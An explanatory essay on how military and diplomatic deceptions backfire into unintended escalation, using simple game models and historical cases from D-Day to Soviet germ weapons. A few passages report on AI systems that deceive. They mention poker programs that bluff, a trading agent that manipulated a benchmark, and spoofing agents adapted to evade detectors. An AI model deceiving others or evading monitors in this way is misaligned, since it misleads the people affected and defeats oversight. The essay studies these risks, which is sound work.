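# Deception That Backfires: How Bluffs, Feints and False Signals Cause Unintended Escalation

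## What does it mean for a deception to backfire?

Deception is an act meant to give another party a false belief that benefits the deceiver. Armies have probably always practised it, but it became a doctrine with its own manuals only in modern times. *Military Deception Much More Than the Fog of War* (2019), an article on ClearanceJobs, a site for defence workers, points to the First World War, when armies moved units in secret and spread false information, and to the Allied efforts to confuse Germany before and during the D-Day landings.

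A deception backfires when it leaves the deceiver worse off than doing nothing would have. Many deceptions merely fail. The target either misses the trick or sees through it, and the deceiver wastes some effort. The damage from a backfire can be slight, such as a lost sale or a lost hand of cards, but between armed opponents it can be a wider or more violent conflict that the deceiver never wanted.

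### The terms

A bluff is a claim or display of strength or resolve that the sender does not have. A poker player who raises on a weak hand is bluffing. Computer programs also bluff. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites AI systems that misled both people and other programs at Texas Hold'em.

A feint is a real but minor move made to draw attention away from the main one, as when a battalion makes a noisy attack on a bridge while the rest of the division crosses upstream. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Battlefield Deception*, the unit making the feint must give the enemy evidence that it is the main attack, so a good feint looks more dangerous than it is.

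A false flag is an act staged so that someone else takes the blame, such as sabotage in which the attackers leave a third country's weapons at the scene. It interferes with attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack. (Faking a surrender to shoot the captors is a different offence, perfidy, which abuses the enemy's trust in legal protection.) Spoofing means feeding a receiver or sensor a counterfeit signal that it treats as real. For example, a transmitter on shore can imitate a navigation satellite so that a passing ship's receiver shows a position several miles off. Radio jamming only drowns the signal in noise, so the crew know they have lost it.

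Cheap talk means messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot check directly, such as a used-car seller's claim that a car has never broken down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the used-car market, an example the economist George Akerlof made famous, to show how the possibility of lying can do harm. Because the buyer cannot take the seller's word, a perfectly good car may go unsold.

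Unintended escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that the party who triggered it did not want. A standard example is General Douglas MacArthur's drive towards the Yalu River in late 1950, which brought China into the Korean War. According to *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the U.S. Army, escalation depends on thresholds that at least one participant considers significant. The parties may disagree about where these thresholds lie, so one side can cross a line without knowing it exists. The other side will probably presume that the crossing was deliberate, especially in a war or a tense crisis. Mazarr and colleagues call this inadvertent escalation and distinguish it from accidental escalation, which might follow a collision between two aircraft. Unintended escalation caused by deception is almost always inadvertent,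 because the deceiver chose the act but misjudged its result.

### From the act to the reply

A deception has five steps: the deceiver does something, the target sees some evidence of it, the target forms a belief, the target acts on that belief, and the deceiver responds. Chen and colleagues formalize the middle of this sequence, borrowing from the study of animal signals. In their version, a sender emits a signal, the receiver forms a belief that differs from what the sender believes, and the receiver takes an action that is reasonable given that belief and that benefits, or could benefit, the sender.

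What matters most to the deceiver is how the target acts. In *Thinking About Deception*, Feer writes that the "object is not to fool the adversary" but to make the adversary predictable and then exploit that. (Some military deception seeks only confusion and delay, according to Army doctrine quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.) Because the result depends on the target's action, a lie can be believed and still lead to disaster. The deceiver controls the act and has some influence over the evidence, but has to guess at everything after that.

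Chen and colleagues deliberately leave intention out of their definition because nobody can be sure that a program has any. But a definition based on whether the sender gains tends to miss backfires, in which the sender is hurt, and only the word "potential" keeps them in. For people and governments, then, it makes more sense to ask what the deceiver was trying to do. For programs, Chen and colleagues offer a usable substitute in three observable signs: the signal becomes more likely as its usefulness to the sender rises, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled interventions show that it changes what the receiver believes and does.

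### Five ways the chain goes wrong

A hypothetical case can illustrate all five. A state that fears invasion lines its border with plywood tanks, hoping its neighbour will think it too strong to attack.

The neighbour may believe the lie but react in a way the deceiver didn't want. For example, it may count the dummy tanks, take them for real and decide to strike before more arrive. The deception has then worked as planned up to the fourth step. In *War and Misperception*, a survey of how errors of judgment lead to war, the political scientist Jervis (1988) writes that a country is especially likely to attack when it thinks it can win now, expects little from diplomacy and sees its military position getting worse. Mazarr and colleagues list several kinds of action that tend to set off escalation, including introducing new capabilities, signalling broader aims than the opponent had assumed,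 and giving the opponent a reason to move first. A bluff or a feint often fakes evidence of these things.

The neighbour may instead draw a third conclusion that is neither the truth nor the lie. Its pilots notice that some of the tanks are plywood, and its generals infer that the real ones have gone elsewhere to prepare an attack, though no such tanks exist. Even honest signals can be misunderstood. When the United States stepped up its bombing of North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder, it wanted to tell Hanoi that continuing the war would do it too much harm, but Mazarr and colleagues report that operational factors muddled the message. Deception is harder still, because the target must understand the false message and miss the true one.

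The neighbour may also stop believing true signals, which is the cry-wolf effect. After finding that one year's tanks are plywood, it dismisses the real tanks that appear the next year and marches into them. True signals can be disbelieved even when nobody has caught a lie. Jervis recalls a historian's remark that the British cabinet would have stopped fearing Russia during the Eastern crisis of the 1870s if it could have read the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. He answers that the cabinet would not have believed the telegrams, because Russia could have used such access to deceive it.

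Sometimes a deception harms an outsider. A third country may mistake dummy tanks near its border for an army massing and mobilise its own, or the target may decide that an ally of the deceiver supplied the tanks and seize that ally's ships. A false flag is meant to harm an outsider by getting it blamed, so it backfires when the blame lands on the wrong outsider or when the outsider hits back.

Last, the deceiver may mislead its own side. Few people are told the secret in order to protect it, so the staff officers who draw up the war plans may count plywood tanks as a real division. A government can also mislead itself if its ministers come to believe a boast they once knew was false.

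These failures combine easily. A neighbour that mobilises because it believed the lie may frighten the deceiver's own generals, who don't know about the deception, into demanding a first strike.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Deception acts on an opponent who already lacks information, and it helps to know what kind is missing. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) distinguishes three cases, using Sparta and Athens as examples. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, as when Sparta does not know whether Athens wants to dominate the Peloponnese or how strong its navy is. Misperception is imperfect observation of what the adversary does, as when a low-ranking Athenian commander acts more aggressively than his leaders wish and Sparta mistakes this for Athenian policy. Misunderstanding is uncertainty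 about what the adversary has seen, or how far it now trusts you. For example, Athens builds ships, sees this as maintaining the status quo, and assumes Sparta agrees, but Sparta sees a threat.

Jervis uses "misperception" far more loosely, to cover wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudged reactions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky would call much of this mistrust.

A small model shows how mistrust alone can start a fight. Two players each choose to be dovish or hawkish. An ordinary player gets 1 if both are dovish, 0 if both are hawkish, *g* for being hawkish towards a dove, and −*l* for being dovish towards a hawk, where *g* is less than 1 and *l* is more than 0. Two ordinary players therefore do best when both are dovish. But each puts some probability, μ, on the other being a bad type who is always hawkish. If ordinary opponents are dovish, being dovish gives (1 − μ) − μ*l* on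 average and being hawkish gives (1 − μ)*g*, so being hawkish is better once μ is above (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*). With *g* at one half and *l* at 1, this limit is one third. If even one player's μ is above the limit, that player turns hawkish, and the other, expecting this, turns hawkish too.

The plywood tanks are meant to change the neighbour's estimate of strength. If they also raise μ, the neighbour's estimate of the probability that the other side is hostile, from a quarter to a half, they cause a war between two parties who both preferred peace.

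Feints, spoofing and false flags act mainly on misperception, since they falsify what the target observes or who seems to have done it. Misunderstanding then follows almost automatically, because a deceiver who sets out plywood tanks does not know what the neighbour made of them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find such errors especially harmful when the same parties meet repeatedly, because one misread act can set off a long run of hostility whose cause the other side cannot see. Earlier work by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, on a single encounter, had suggested that tragic spirals between states that only want security should make up a small share of conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when encounters are repeated, such conflict can remain quite likely even as the chance of any one misperception shrinks towards zero. These results concern stylised players, and nobody has measured the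 chance of misperception in a real crisis. Still, they give some reason to worry about deceptions even if they seldom go wrong.

### Four checks

Many escalations in history happened around the same time as a deception, which can get too much of the blame because it makes a good story. Four questions help to tell whether the deception caused the escalation.

1. Did someone intend a false belief?
2. Did the target form it?
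3. Did the belief drive the response?
4. Would the response have come anyway?

MacArthur's advance to the Yalu is not a case of deception backfiring, because it involved no deception. Secretary of State Dean Acheson gravely misjudged the danger of Chinese intervention. According to Jervis, he saw no danger because he thought the Chinese understood that America was no threat to them.

It is often very hard to establish whether the target formed the belief. Jervis notes that one usually has to infer a leader's views from conflicting evidence and separate what he believed from what he wanted others to think he believed, and that some leaders have no settled view until they have acted and need one that fits what they did. A government's later statement that "we were deceived" may be true, but it is also a convenient thing to say.

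The third and fourth questions rule out the most cases. Jervis lists many errors that preceded the Second World War, including Hitler's doubts in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight, and concludes that correcting them would not have kept the peace, because both sides preferred war to the concessions that peace required. He thinks the misjudged intentions of July 1914 were probably not crucial either, though he adds that the leaders of 1914 would have held back had they known what four years of fighting would bring. A visible spiral doesn't settle the question either. Japan and the United States exchanged increasingly harsh threats through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor, but Jervis thinks the exchange mostly revealed aims that were incompatible from the start.

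Participants are especially poor witnesses on the fourth question. Soviet leaders apparently saw the Western reaction to their invasion of Afghanistan as part of a hostile plan that would have produced the same measures anyway. People who think like that will always say the response was coming regardless. Because the question is about something that did not happen, historians can rarely give a firm answer, and "probably" is often the best they can offer. Researchers who experiment with programs have an advantage here because they can rerun the same encounter without the lie.

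### Why researchers now study deception among AI agents

Most work on deceptive AI has asked whether programs will deceive people. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents acting for different people also have reasons to deceive one another, since they have private information and different goals, and that differences in the size of the models and their data may make this easier. In early 2025 they described the problem as under-explored. Their evidence came largely from simulated markets. In one experiment, an agent trained only to make a profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled the other traders about market conditions. Another experiment adapted market spoofing, in which traders place orders to create a false impression of demand, to evade progressively better detectors, though it lost some of its effect each time. Armed forces had meanwhile begun testing language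 models for military planning, and Hammond and colleagues warn that command systems that are not robust, or are more prone to conflict, could cause rapid unintended escalation. They also allow that a suitably robust system might avoid some of the errors of judgment that make human conflicts worse.

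## When does military deception work, and why does it misfire?

Most of the theory of military deception comes from the two world wars, especially the British and American schemes that hid the plans for the landings in Sicily and Normandy. *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969), the pioneering collection of cases, covers more than a hundred battles and campaigns, from the German attack on Liège in 1914 to the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. It compares what the attacker planned with what the defender expected and which warnings got through.

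Two studies for the CIA in 1980 tried to draw general rules from such cases. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) set out propositions about how a deception proceeds and what helps it succeed. *Deception Maxims* listed ten rules for planners. The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2*, the battlefield deception manual cited earlier on feints, follows those rules closely. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) offered an explanation from experimental psychology.

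Daniel and colleagues concluded that deception almost always helps those who try it. They found this odd, because a planted signal can arrive garbled or not at all, and the target can misread or dismiss it. They reasoned that the target is searching eagerly for signs of the enemy's intentions and the deceiver is just as eager to supply them, so the target will at least consider most well-designed signals.

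### Working with what the enemy already believes

The first maxim, known as Magruder's principle, is that it is easier to maintain an enemy's existing belief than to give him a new one. According to Heuer, this is because intelligence analysts usually start on a problem early, when the evidence is vague and their expectations most affect how they read it. Their first impression then distorts their reading of later, clearer evidence. New reports arrive in small pieces, and no single one is strong enough to change their minds. American analysts had this problem before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. By their own account, they hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and never weighed the evidence as a whole.

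Before D-Day the Allies knew from Ultra, their reading of coded German messages, that Hitler expected the invasion at the Pas de Calais. They landed in Normandy and used an imaginary army in south-east England to maintain that belief. According to Daniel and colleagues, powerful German forces were still waiting near Calais six weeks after the landing. Germany likewise exploited what Stalin already believed. He assumed that Germany would issue an ultimatum before attacking, as it had before its moves against Czechoslovakia and Poland, and when rumours of an ultimatum began to circulate in 1941, the Germans encouraged them. Dozens of true warnings reached Moscow, but Stalin apparently dismissed them as Allied provocations. His assumption rested on about two cases, which fits the second maxim, on mental limits such as the habit of drawing firm conclusions from very few cases.

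Another such limit is that people miss a change if it comes slowly enough. In February 1942 German warships escaped up the English Channel because the Germans had increased their jamming so gradually that British coastal radar crews had grown used to it. The British also exploited habit in August 1943. They had repeatedly sent Mosquito bombers to Berlin along one route, so when eight flew it on the night of the raid on the rocket works at Peenemünde, 203 German fighters went to Berlin. The U.S. Army manual records that 40 of the 597 bombers sent to Peenemünde were lost, and cites a German estimate that another 160 might have been lost without the ruse.

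The manual also draws on a historical database of 131 deceptions. In 110 of them, or 84 percent, planners built the scheme around something the enemy already believed. Surprise was more likely in these cases. The 84 percent is how often planners did this, not a success rate.

Deception that contradicts what the enemy already believes can work, but it is harder. In 1943 the Allies ran an operation called Cockade to persuade the Germans that a cross-Channel invasion was coming in September. German intelligence thought, correctly, that Britain did not have the resources. The execution was also poor. Only eight of fourteen planned raids took place. One raiding party turned back when it saw a trawler, gave up its second attempt because of the weather, and landed on its third but could not climb the cliffs. The Germans seem not to have noticed. The British learned from this, and the next year,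 with 35 to 40 divisions available for the crossing, they invented enough others to double the force the Germans thought they faced.

If a deceiver must change the target's mind, Heuer advises starting with strong evidence that the target cannot ignore and quickly following it with more. Operation Mincemeat did roughly this before the invasion of Sicily. The British planted false plans on a corpse dressed as an officer, and Hitler altered his orders as soon as he had seen the report on them. Daniel and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people weigh unwelcome evidence most fairly when they face a decision but have time to think, and that people who are relaxed or badly rushed fall back on their earlier beliefs. Crises tend to rush people, so a crisis is a poor time to persuade a frightened government that it is wrong about the danger.

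### Channels, leaks and timing

Another maxim is that deception gets harder as the target gains sources of information, and easier as the deceiver controls more of them. The British had turned the whole German spy network in England, and German air reconnaissance there had dwindled, so the Germans had few ways to check the false story. Around the Mediterranean, independent German agents kept reporting what they saw, and deception was less precise.

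The tenth maxim is that a planted leak should not be too convenient. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft carrying the real plans for the attack on Holland and Belgium came down in Belgium, and the authorities took the plans for a trick. In North Africa, the British let the Germans capture an armoured car containing a false map of which ground was passable, and the Germans relied on it. Daniel and colleagues describe a survey of ten such windfalls. The targets accepted all five fakes and dismissed four of the five real ones, perhaps because the deceivers had worked to make the losses look plausible, and nobody does that for a genuine loss. Ten cases are very few, but they suggest that suspicion alone doesn't protect a target from deception. They also suggest that a government trying to reassure a rival by letting it see true plans may not be believed.

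The remaining advice on timing is to save a good trick for high stakes, and to put off whatever would give the game away until the last moment, so that an enemy who sees through the deception has no time to recover. Both rules make sense in a battle. For anyone worried about escalation they are less comfortable. The first means that a rival's honesty in small matters says little about its honesty in large ones. The second leaves the target to discover the truth at the moment when it has the least time to think. (The manual also recommends repeated false alarms, which wear down the enemy's attention and cause problems of their own for honest warnings.)

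### Confusing the enemy or making him certain

Daniel and colleagues distinguish deception that increases ambiguity from deception that misleads. The first kind surrounds the truth with alternatives, so that the target delays or spreads its forces thinly. Before Normandy, for example, the Allies threatened Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean at the same time. Misleading deception makes one wrong answer so attractive that the target commits fully to it, as Stalin did in 1941. Planners usually aim to mislead because the reward is greater, but commanders rarely rely entirely on one forecast, so an attempt to mislead often only confuses them.

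A simple game from the maxims shows how much confusion can help an attacker. The attacker can strike one of *n* sites, and the defender can guard only one. If every site looks equally likely, the defender guards the right one with probability 1/*n*, so the attack succeeds with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. With two sites, that is 1/2. If the attacker invents a threat to a third site that the defender takes as seriously as the others, the probability rises to 2/3, even though the attacker never goes near that site. An equally convincing threat to a fourth site raises it to 3/4.

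The probability approaches 1 as threats multiply, but each threat adds less than the one before. Going from *n* sites to *n* + 1 adds 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), so the third site adds 1/6, the fourth 1/12 and the eleventh less than 1/100. Too many threats can also undermine the deception. The planners of the Sicily landings abandoned simulated threats to northern and western France and to two small islands because so many threats would have strained belief and because Sicily would have stood out as almost the only place not threatened.

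The same game also describes misleading deception. The attack succeeds with probability 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that the defender guards the real target. Confusion among *n* plausible sites lowers *q* to 1/*n*. If the defender is convinced that the attack will come at the wrong site, *q* is zero and the attack is certain to succeed. But if there are only two sites and the defender sees through the lie, *q* rises to 1 and the attack fails. Exposure does less damage to an attacker who relies on confusion. With three plausible threats, having one exposed lowers the chance of success only from 2/3 to 1/2.

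The defender in this game can only choose where to defend. A real defender can also strike first, call up reserves or bring in an ally, and every invented threat gives it another reason to do so. In a rough extension of the game, let *V* be the value of winning the battle and *L* the loss from a wider war. Adding a threat to *n* existing ones is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a wider war by less than *V*/(*n*(*n* + 1)*L*). If *L* is ten times *V*, the limit is 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points, for a third threat and 1/120 for a fourth. Nobody can estimate such risks to within a percentage point, and a planner who considers only the battle will tend to invent too many threats.

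### Strengthening a dangerous belief

Magruder's principle applies to any belief, including the belief that the deceiver is about to attack. The Allies repeatedly exploited Hitler's known fear of an invasion of the Balkans, and they risked little by doing so because they were already in a full-scale war with him. Between two states at peace, if the target's strongest conviction is that its rival is hostile, a deception built on that conviction will be the easiest to make believable and the most likely to start a fight.

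The choice of target can make escalation more likely. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Army doctrine from 2019 recommends using deception to increase ambiguity when the enemy commander is indecisive and avoids risk. For strong-minded commanders who accept more risk, it recommends deception that confirms what they already think. This is sensible advice for winning a battle, but a confident risk-taker is probably also the person most inclined to act first once he feels sure of a threat.

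A deceiver may also be unable to undo a belief it has created. Heuer describes how the British tried to discredit one of the German agents they had turned, hoping to make their other double agents look more reliable. The man followed British instructions to behave more and more blatantly like a double agent, but the Germans kept trusting him. A government that has bluffed a rival into alarm may meet the same resistance when it tries to calm the rival down, with the added difficulty that the rival will suspect a trick.

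Deceivers tend to miss these problems because they know their own message too well. Heuer argues that planners who sat through the meetings where the story took shape overrate how clear it will be to someone who was not there. The target may give great weight to a detail the planners thought trivial. Such misreadings matter little when the aim is to confirm an existing belief, but they matter much more when the aim is to make the target afraid enough to hold back but not so afraid that it strikes.

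### How feedback deceives the planner

The eighth maxim is to find out how the target is reacting. Daniel and colleagues consider feedback valuable because it lets a deceiver adapt, and the Allies had an excellent source in Ultra decrypts. After D-Day, the decrypts showed that the Germans still expected a second landing at Calais, so the Allies kept up the deception for nearly two months.

Norway shows the limits of feedback. Before D-Day, the Allies threatened to invade Norway to stop Hitler from moving troops to France. Ultra showed no major movement out of Norway, and the deceivers in London took this as proof of success. The U.S. Army manual calls this "a completely wrong assessment", since Hitler kept his troops there because he thought of Norway as his "zone of destiny". Daniel and colleagues, however, credit the multiple invasion threats with helping to hold German forces there. The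 manual's view seems safer, since Hitler's attachment to Norway would have kept the troops there without any deception, though a small effect is hard to rule out.

When a deception is meant to stop a target from moving, planners see the same result whether the deception worked or the target was never going to move. Suppose the planners think there is a 50 percent chance that the Germans believe the story, and that the troops are certain to stay if they do and 90 percent likely to stay if they don't. Seeing the troops stay should then raise the planners' confidence only to about 53 percent. The planners in London treated it as near-certain proof. Any government that bluffs to prevent an attack can make the same mistake. When no attack comes, it will probably credit the bluff and be more willing to try a bigger one.

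Feedback can also be false. Daniel and colleagues point out that a target who realises the deceiver is watching can send back false signals. The British controlled German agents in England, so they knew well that an enemy could take over a spy network, but this did not stop German military intelligence from controlling all the Allied agents in Holland for several years.

### How far to trust the record

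Deception looks successful in these studies partly because of how the cases were found. About halfway through his research, Whaley began looking closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise. Only six of his cases were already labelled as deceptions when he found them. This rule of thumb works very well for uncovering forgotten ruses, but it tends to miss ruses that surprised nobody. Heuer argues that people overestimate how common deception is because successful deceptions attract historians and the public and so are remembered, while operations without deception do not.

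It is just as hard to tell whether a deception deserves credit for a success. The target of a deception that confirms a belief might have kept that belief anyway, and the target of one that adds confusion might have been confused enough already. Daniel and colleagues note that these two types are the most common and the hardest to evaluate. They quote with approval R. F. Hesketh, who helped run the Calais deception and later wrote its history. Hesketh compared deceivers who claim too much credit with Aesop's fly, which sat on a chariot's axle and thought it was raising the dust.

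The Army manual is unusual in listing failures. The one most relevant to escalation happened in early 1942, when the Germans held a sector east of Vyazma, near Moscow, with very few troops. In an operation called Elephantiasis, they broadcast false radio traffic to suggest that a heavy force of the Fourth Army was defending it. The Russians quickly attacked with a superior force. The manual leaves open whether they saw through the trick, which relied on radio alone, and realized how few troops it was hiding, or believed it and brought enough troops to beat the imaginary force as well as the real one. They might also have attacked anyway, so the example only suggests that the deception provoked the attack.

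Daniel and colleagues conclude that if the target ignores, dismisses or misinterprets the signals, the deceiver is "probably not worse off". Most of their examples come from armies already at war, where a misreading could hardly start a conflict. In the exceptions, such as Germany's deception of Stalin before June 1941, the deceiver was itself preparing to attack. But when a neighbour at peace misinterprets a signal, a deceiver who wanted no war can end up much worse off. Daniel and colleagues do say that a deception should be judged by whether the deceiver benefits from what the target does, and one that provoked a ruinous pre-emptive war would fail that test. But they add that deceptions often get credit for success as soon as the target believes the story. The Army manual's figures count surprise and leave out any later harm to the deceiver.

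### Deception under constant watch

Satellites, drones and phone cameras have multiplied the sources that a deceiver does not control, which by the rule about channels should help the side trying to detect the deception. But Regens and Vandepeer (2023) argue in *Piercing the Veil of Darkness* that the growing volume and speed of information, together with shorter deadlines for decisions, make it harder to tell a ruse from a real intention. As an example, they cite pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian Twitter users, who gave vastly different reports of the war in Ukraine. They also stress that intelligence agencies are both the means of detecting deception and the channel through which it arrives, so collecting more information can mean taking in more deception.

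These views are easier to reconcile if one separates deception that depends on the enemy being certain from deception that only needs the enemy to be confused. A single contradictory photograph can ruin the first kind, and there are now many more photographs, but the second kind can use the extra noise. Constant surveillance also exposes equipment much better than intentions, since a column of tanks that everyone can see may still turn left or right.

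Artificial intelligence could help either the detector or the deceiver. A program could weigh all the evidence at once, which the analysts of 1973 did not do, and it has no written forecast to defend. But a deceiver with a copy of the program could privately try out ruses on it until one worked. The market-spoofing experiment that Hammond and colleagues reported is the closest thing to a test in the studies already described, and it gave the detector a modest edge in one artificial setting. Heuer thought that better collection and greater alertness were often not enough against deception, and recommended aids to reasoning and a staff devoted to the problem. Even a neighbour that can reliably identify plywood tanks still has to guess why they are there.

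## How can a bluff of strength bring on what it was meant to prevent?

Suppose a state does not know whether its neighbour is strong or weak. A weak neighbour does no harm, but a strong one will inflict a loss of 100 if the state is unarmed and 40 if it is armed. Arming costs 20. If the state believes the neighbour is strong with probability *p*, its expected total loss is 100*p* if it stays unarmed and 20 + 40*p* if it arms. Arming is therefore better when 60*p* is more than 20, or *p* is above 1/3.

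The neighbour is weak, and the state thinks this is likely, with *p* at 0.2. The state expects to lose 20 if it stays unarmed and 28 if it arms, so it does not arm. The neighbour, afraid that others will exploit its weakness, then parades rockets that do not work. The state raises its estimate to 0.5. It now expects to lose 50 unarmed and 40 armed, so it arms. The parade convinced the state, as the neighbour intended, but the neighbour still has no working rockets and now faces a better-armed rival.

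The neighbour presumably hoped for a different response, such as a concession. Suppose conceding removes the danger but leaves the state with a loss of *c*. If *c* is 30, conceding means a smaller loss than arming once *p* reaches 0.5, and the bluff succeeds. If *c* is 50, the state arms at any estimate between 1/3 and 3/4 and concedes only above 3/4. If *c* is more than 60, it never concedes, because its total loss from arming is never more than 60. So a bluff is most likely to set off arming when the demand behind it is large and the target only half believes it.

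The bluffer's reputation matters too. Suppose strong neighbours always hold the parade, and a state initially puts the probability that its neighbour is strong at 0.2. If a quarter of weak neighbours also hold the parade, seeing one should raise that estimate to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), which is 0.5. If half of them do, the estimate rises only to 1/3, and the state has no reason to prefer arming. A bluff therefore frightens people most when it comes from someone who seldom bluffs, whether a general or a language model playing one in a simulated crisis.

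### Why the weak bluff anyway

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explained why rational governments bluff. He argued that because war is costly, there should be some bargain that both sides prefer to fighting, so an explanation of war has to show why they fail to reach it. He found essentially two reasons that hold for strictly rational leaders. States have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit credibly to a bargain that both would like.

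An example with invented numbers shows the incentive to bluff. Two states dispute territory worth 100, and war would do 20 worth of damage to each. If they are evenly matched, each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30. But if one has a four-in-five chance of winning, it expects 80 − 20 = 60 from fighting and the other expects 20 − 20 = 0.

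The other state does not know whether its rival is strong or evenly matched. It can offer 30, which only an evenly matched rival will accept, or 60, which either will accept. Let *q* be the probability the state assigns to its rival being strong. The low offer leaves the state with 70 if the rival accepts and nothing if there is a war, or 70(1 − *q*) on average. The high offer leaves it with 40 for certain, so the low offer is better until *q* passes 3/7, about 0.43. An evenly matched rival can therefore double its share, from 30 to 60, by raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.5.

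The target here could only pay, but the same change of belief led the state in the earlier example to arm, because it could do something about its fear. A government planning a bluff tends to picture a target that can only pay.

The incentive to bluff also harms rivals who really are strong. An evenly matched rival would claim to be strong too, so a strong one may not be believed. It may then get a low offer and go to war, although both sides would have preferred a 60–40 split.

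### Khrushchev's missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach another continent, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Over the next four years the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were making such missiles in large numbers. In fact the rocket was huge and slow to prepare, and the Soviet Union put only a handful into service. Some American forecasts predicted that it would have several hundred by the early 1960s. The "missile gap" became a political slogan in the United States, and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign.

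By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown how few missiles the Soviet Union had. In October, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. By then Kennedy had already sped up work on Minuteman, a long-range missile kept ready in an underground silo. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 of them.

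Khrushchev certainly meant to create a false belief in a missile gap, and many Americans came to hold it, although President Eisenhower doubted it because he had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes. It is harder to say how much the belief drove the American build-up. Kennedy ordered a faster build-up early in 1961, while the gap was still in dispute, so the bluff may well have affected the timing. It cannot explain the decision to go on to 1,000 missiles after Washington knew the truth. The Air Force wanted still more, and a president who had campaigned on American weakness could not easily cut the programme. The Soviet missile test of 1957 was also genuine, and any American government would have responded to a rival that was learning to hit its cities. The boasts probably made the build-up faster and perhaps larger, but some build-up would have happened anyway.

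In the worked example, a state should stop arming once its estimate falls back below 1/3. In practice, governments rarely cancel missiles on order just because the original reason for them has gone, since contractors and generals have a stake in them and the money is already budgeted. So when Khrushchev's bluff was exposed, he faced a larger American force than when he started, and everyone now knew he was weak. Many historians count that weakness among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

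Soviet planners kept using the method. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the Soviet General Staff in the early 1970s thought the military balance heavily favoured the United States. It responded with a crash missile programme and deception meant to make Soviet forces look more advanced than they were. The deception persuaded senior American officials that the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical weapons. Harold Brown, US defense secretary in the late 1970s, thought the Soviet Union was likely to use them even if NATO did not. A Soviet general who had worked on strategy later said that chemical weapons were a secondary weapon, kept for retaliation.

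This was more exaggeration than invention, since Russia later declared a stockpile of 40,000 tons, and Zilinskas believes the true Soviet figure was much higher. The Americans were wrong about how willing the Soviet army was to use it. A weak state had again tried to look strong, and this led its opponent to expect chemical attack in any serious war.

### The American germ weapons that did not exist

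The United States government once made a similar mistake, and the results may have been worse. From 1965 the FBI and the U.S. Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to a committee of Congress, says the aim was to mislead Soviet spies and defence scientists. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a historian's notes on a talk by Leitenberg, gives one origin of the story. Soviet observers had apparently watched an American test of a biological agent near Johnston Island in the Pacific. The Army and the FBI used a double agent to make them think the test had involved a different pathogen or toxin, and to tell them that the American programme was going strong.

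On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, but the double agent kept telling the Soviets that it continued in secret. According to Leitenberg, other government agencies knew nothing about these messages. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. In April 1972 the two governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but had no provision for inspections.

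The operation made it look as if the United States still had a weapon it had just given up, so it had the same effect on a Soviet reader as a bluff of strength, even though it was never meant to deter anyone.

According to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. The programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the day the treaty came into force in 1975. Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics and evaded detection, and the programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. Anthrax that escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 68 people.

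Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence, secretly worked for the Americans and passed false reports to his superiors. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been a little too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas devoted a chapter to the affair in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). A review by the Federation of American Scientists quotes the book as calling the disinformation "a horrendous mistake" and reports that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), in the Bangor Daily News, quotes a stronger sentence from the book, that the disinformation "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme.

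Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the disinformation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty on a massive scale. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior weapons scientists. He also had Central Committee papers that never mention the disinformation, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Leitenberg himself says they provide no information on the matter. The interviews are better evidence, though they record what people remembered, or chose to say, decades later.

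The two claims can both be true because they concern different decisions. The Soviet leadership could have decided to break the treaty for its own reasons and then put more effort into anthrax because it thought the Americans were doing the same. The anthrax claim is the more plausible of the two, but the public evidence for it is thin, and even the book qualifies it with "may".

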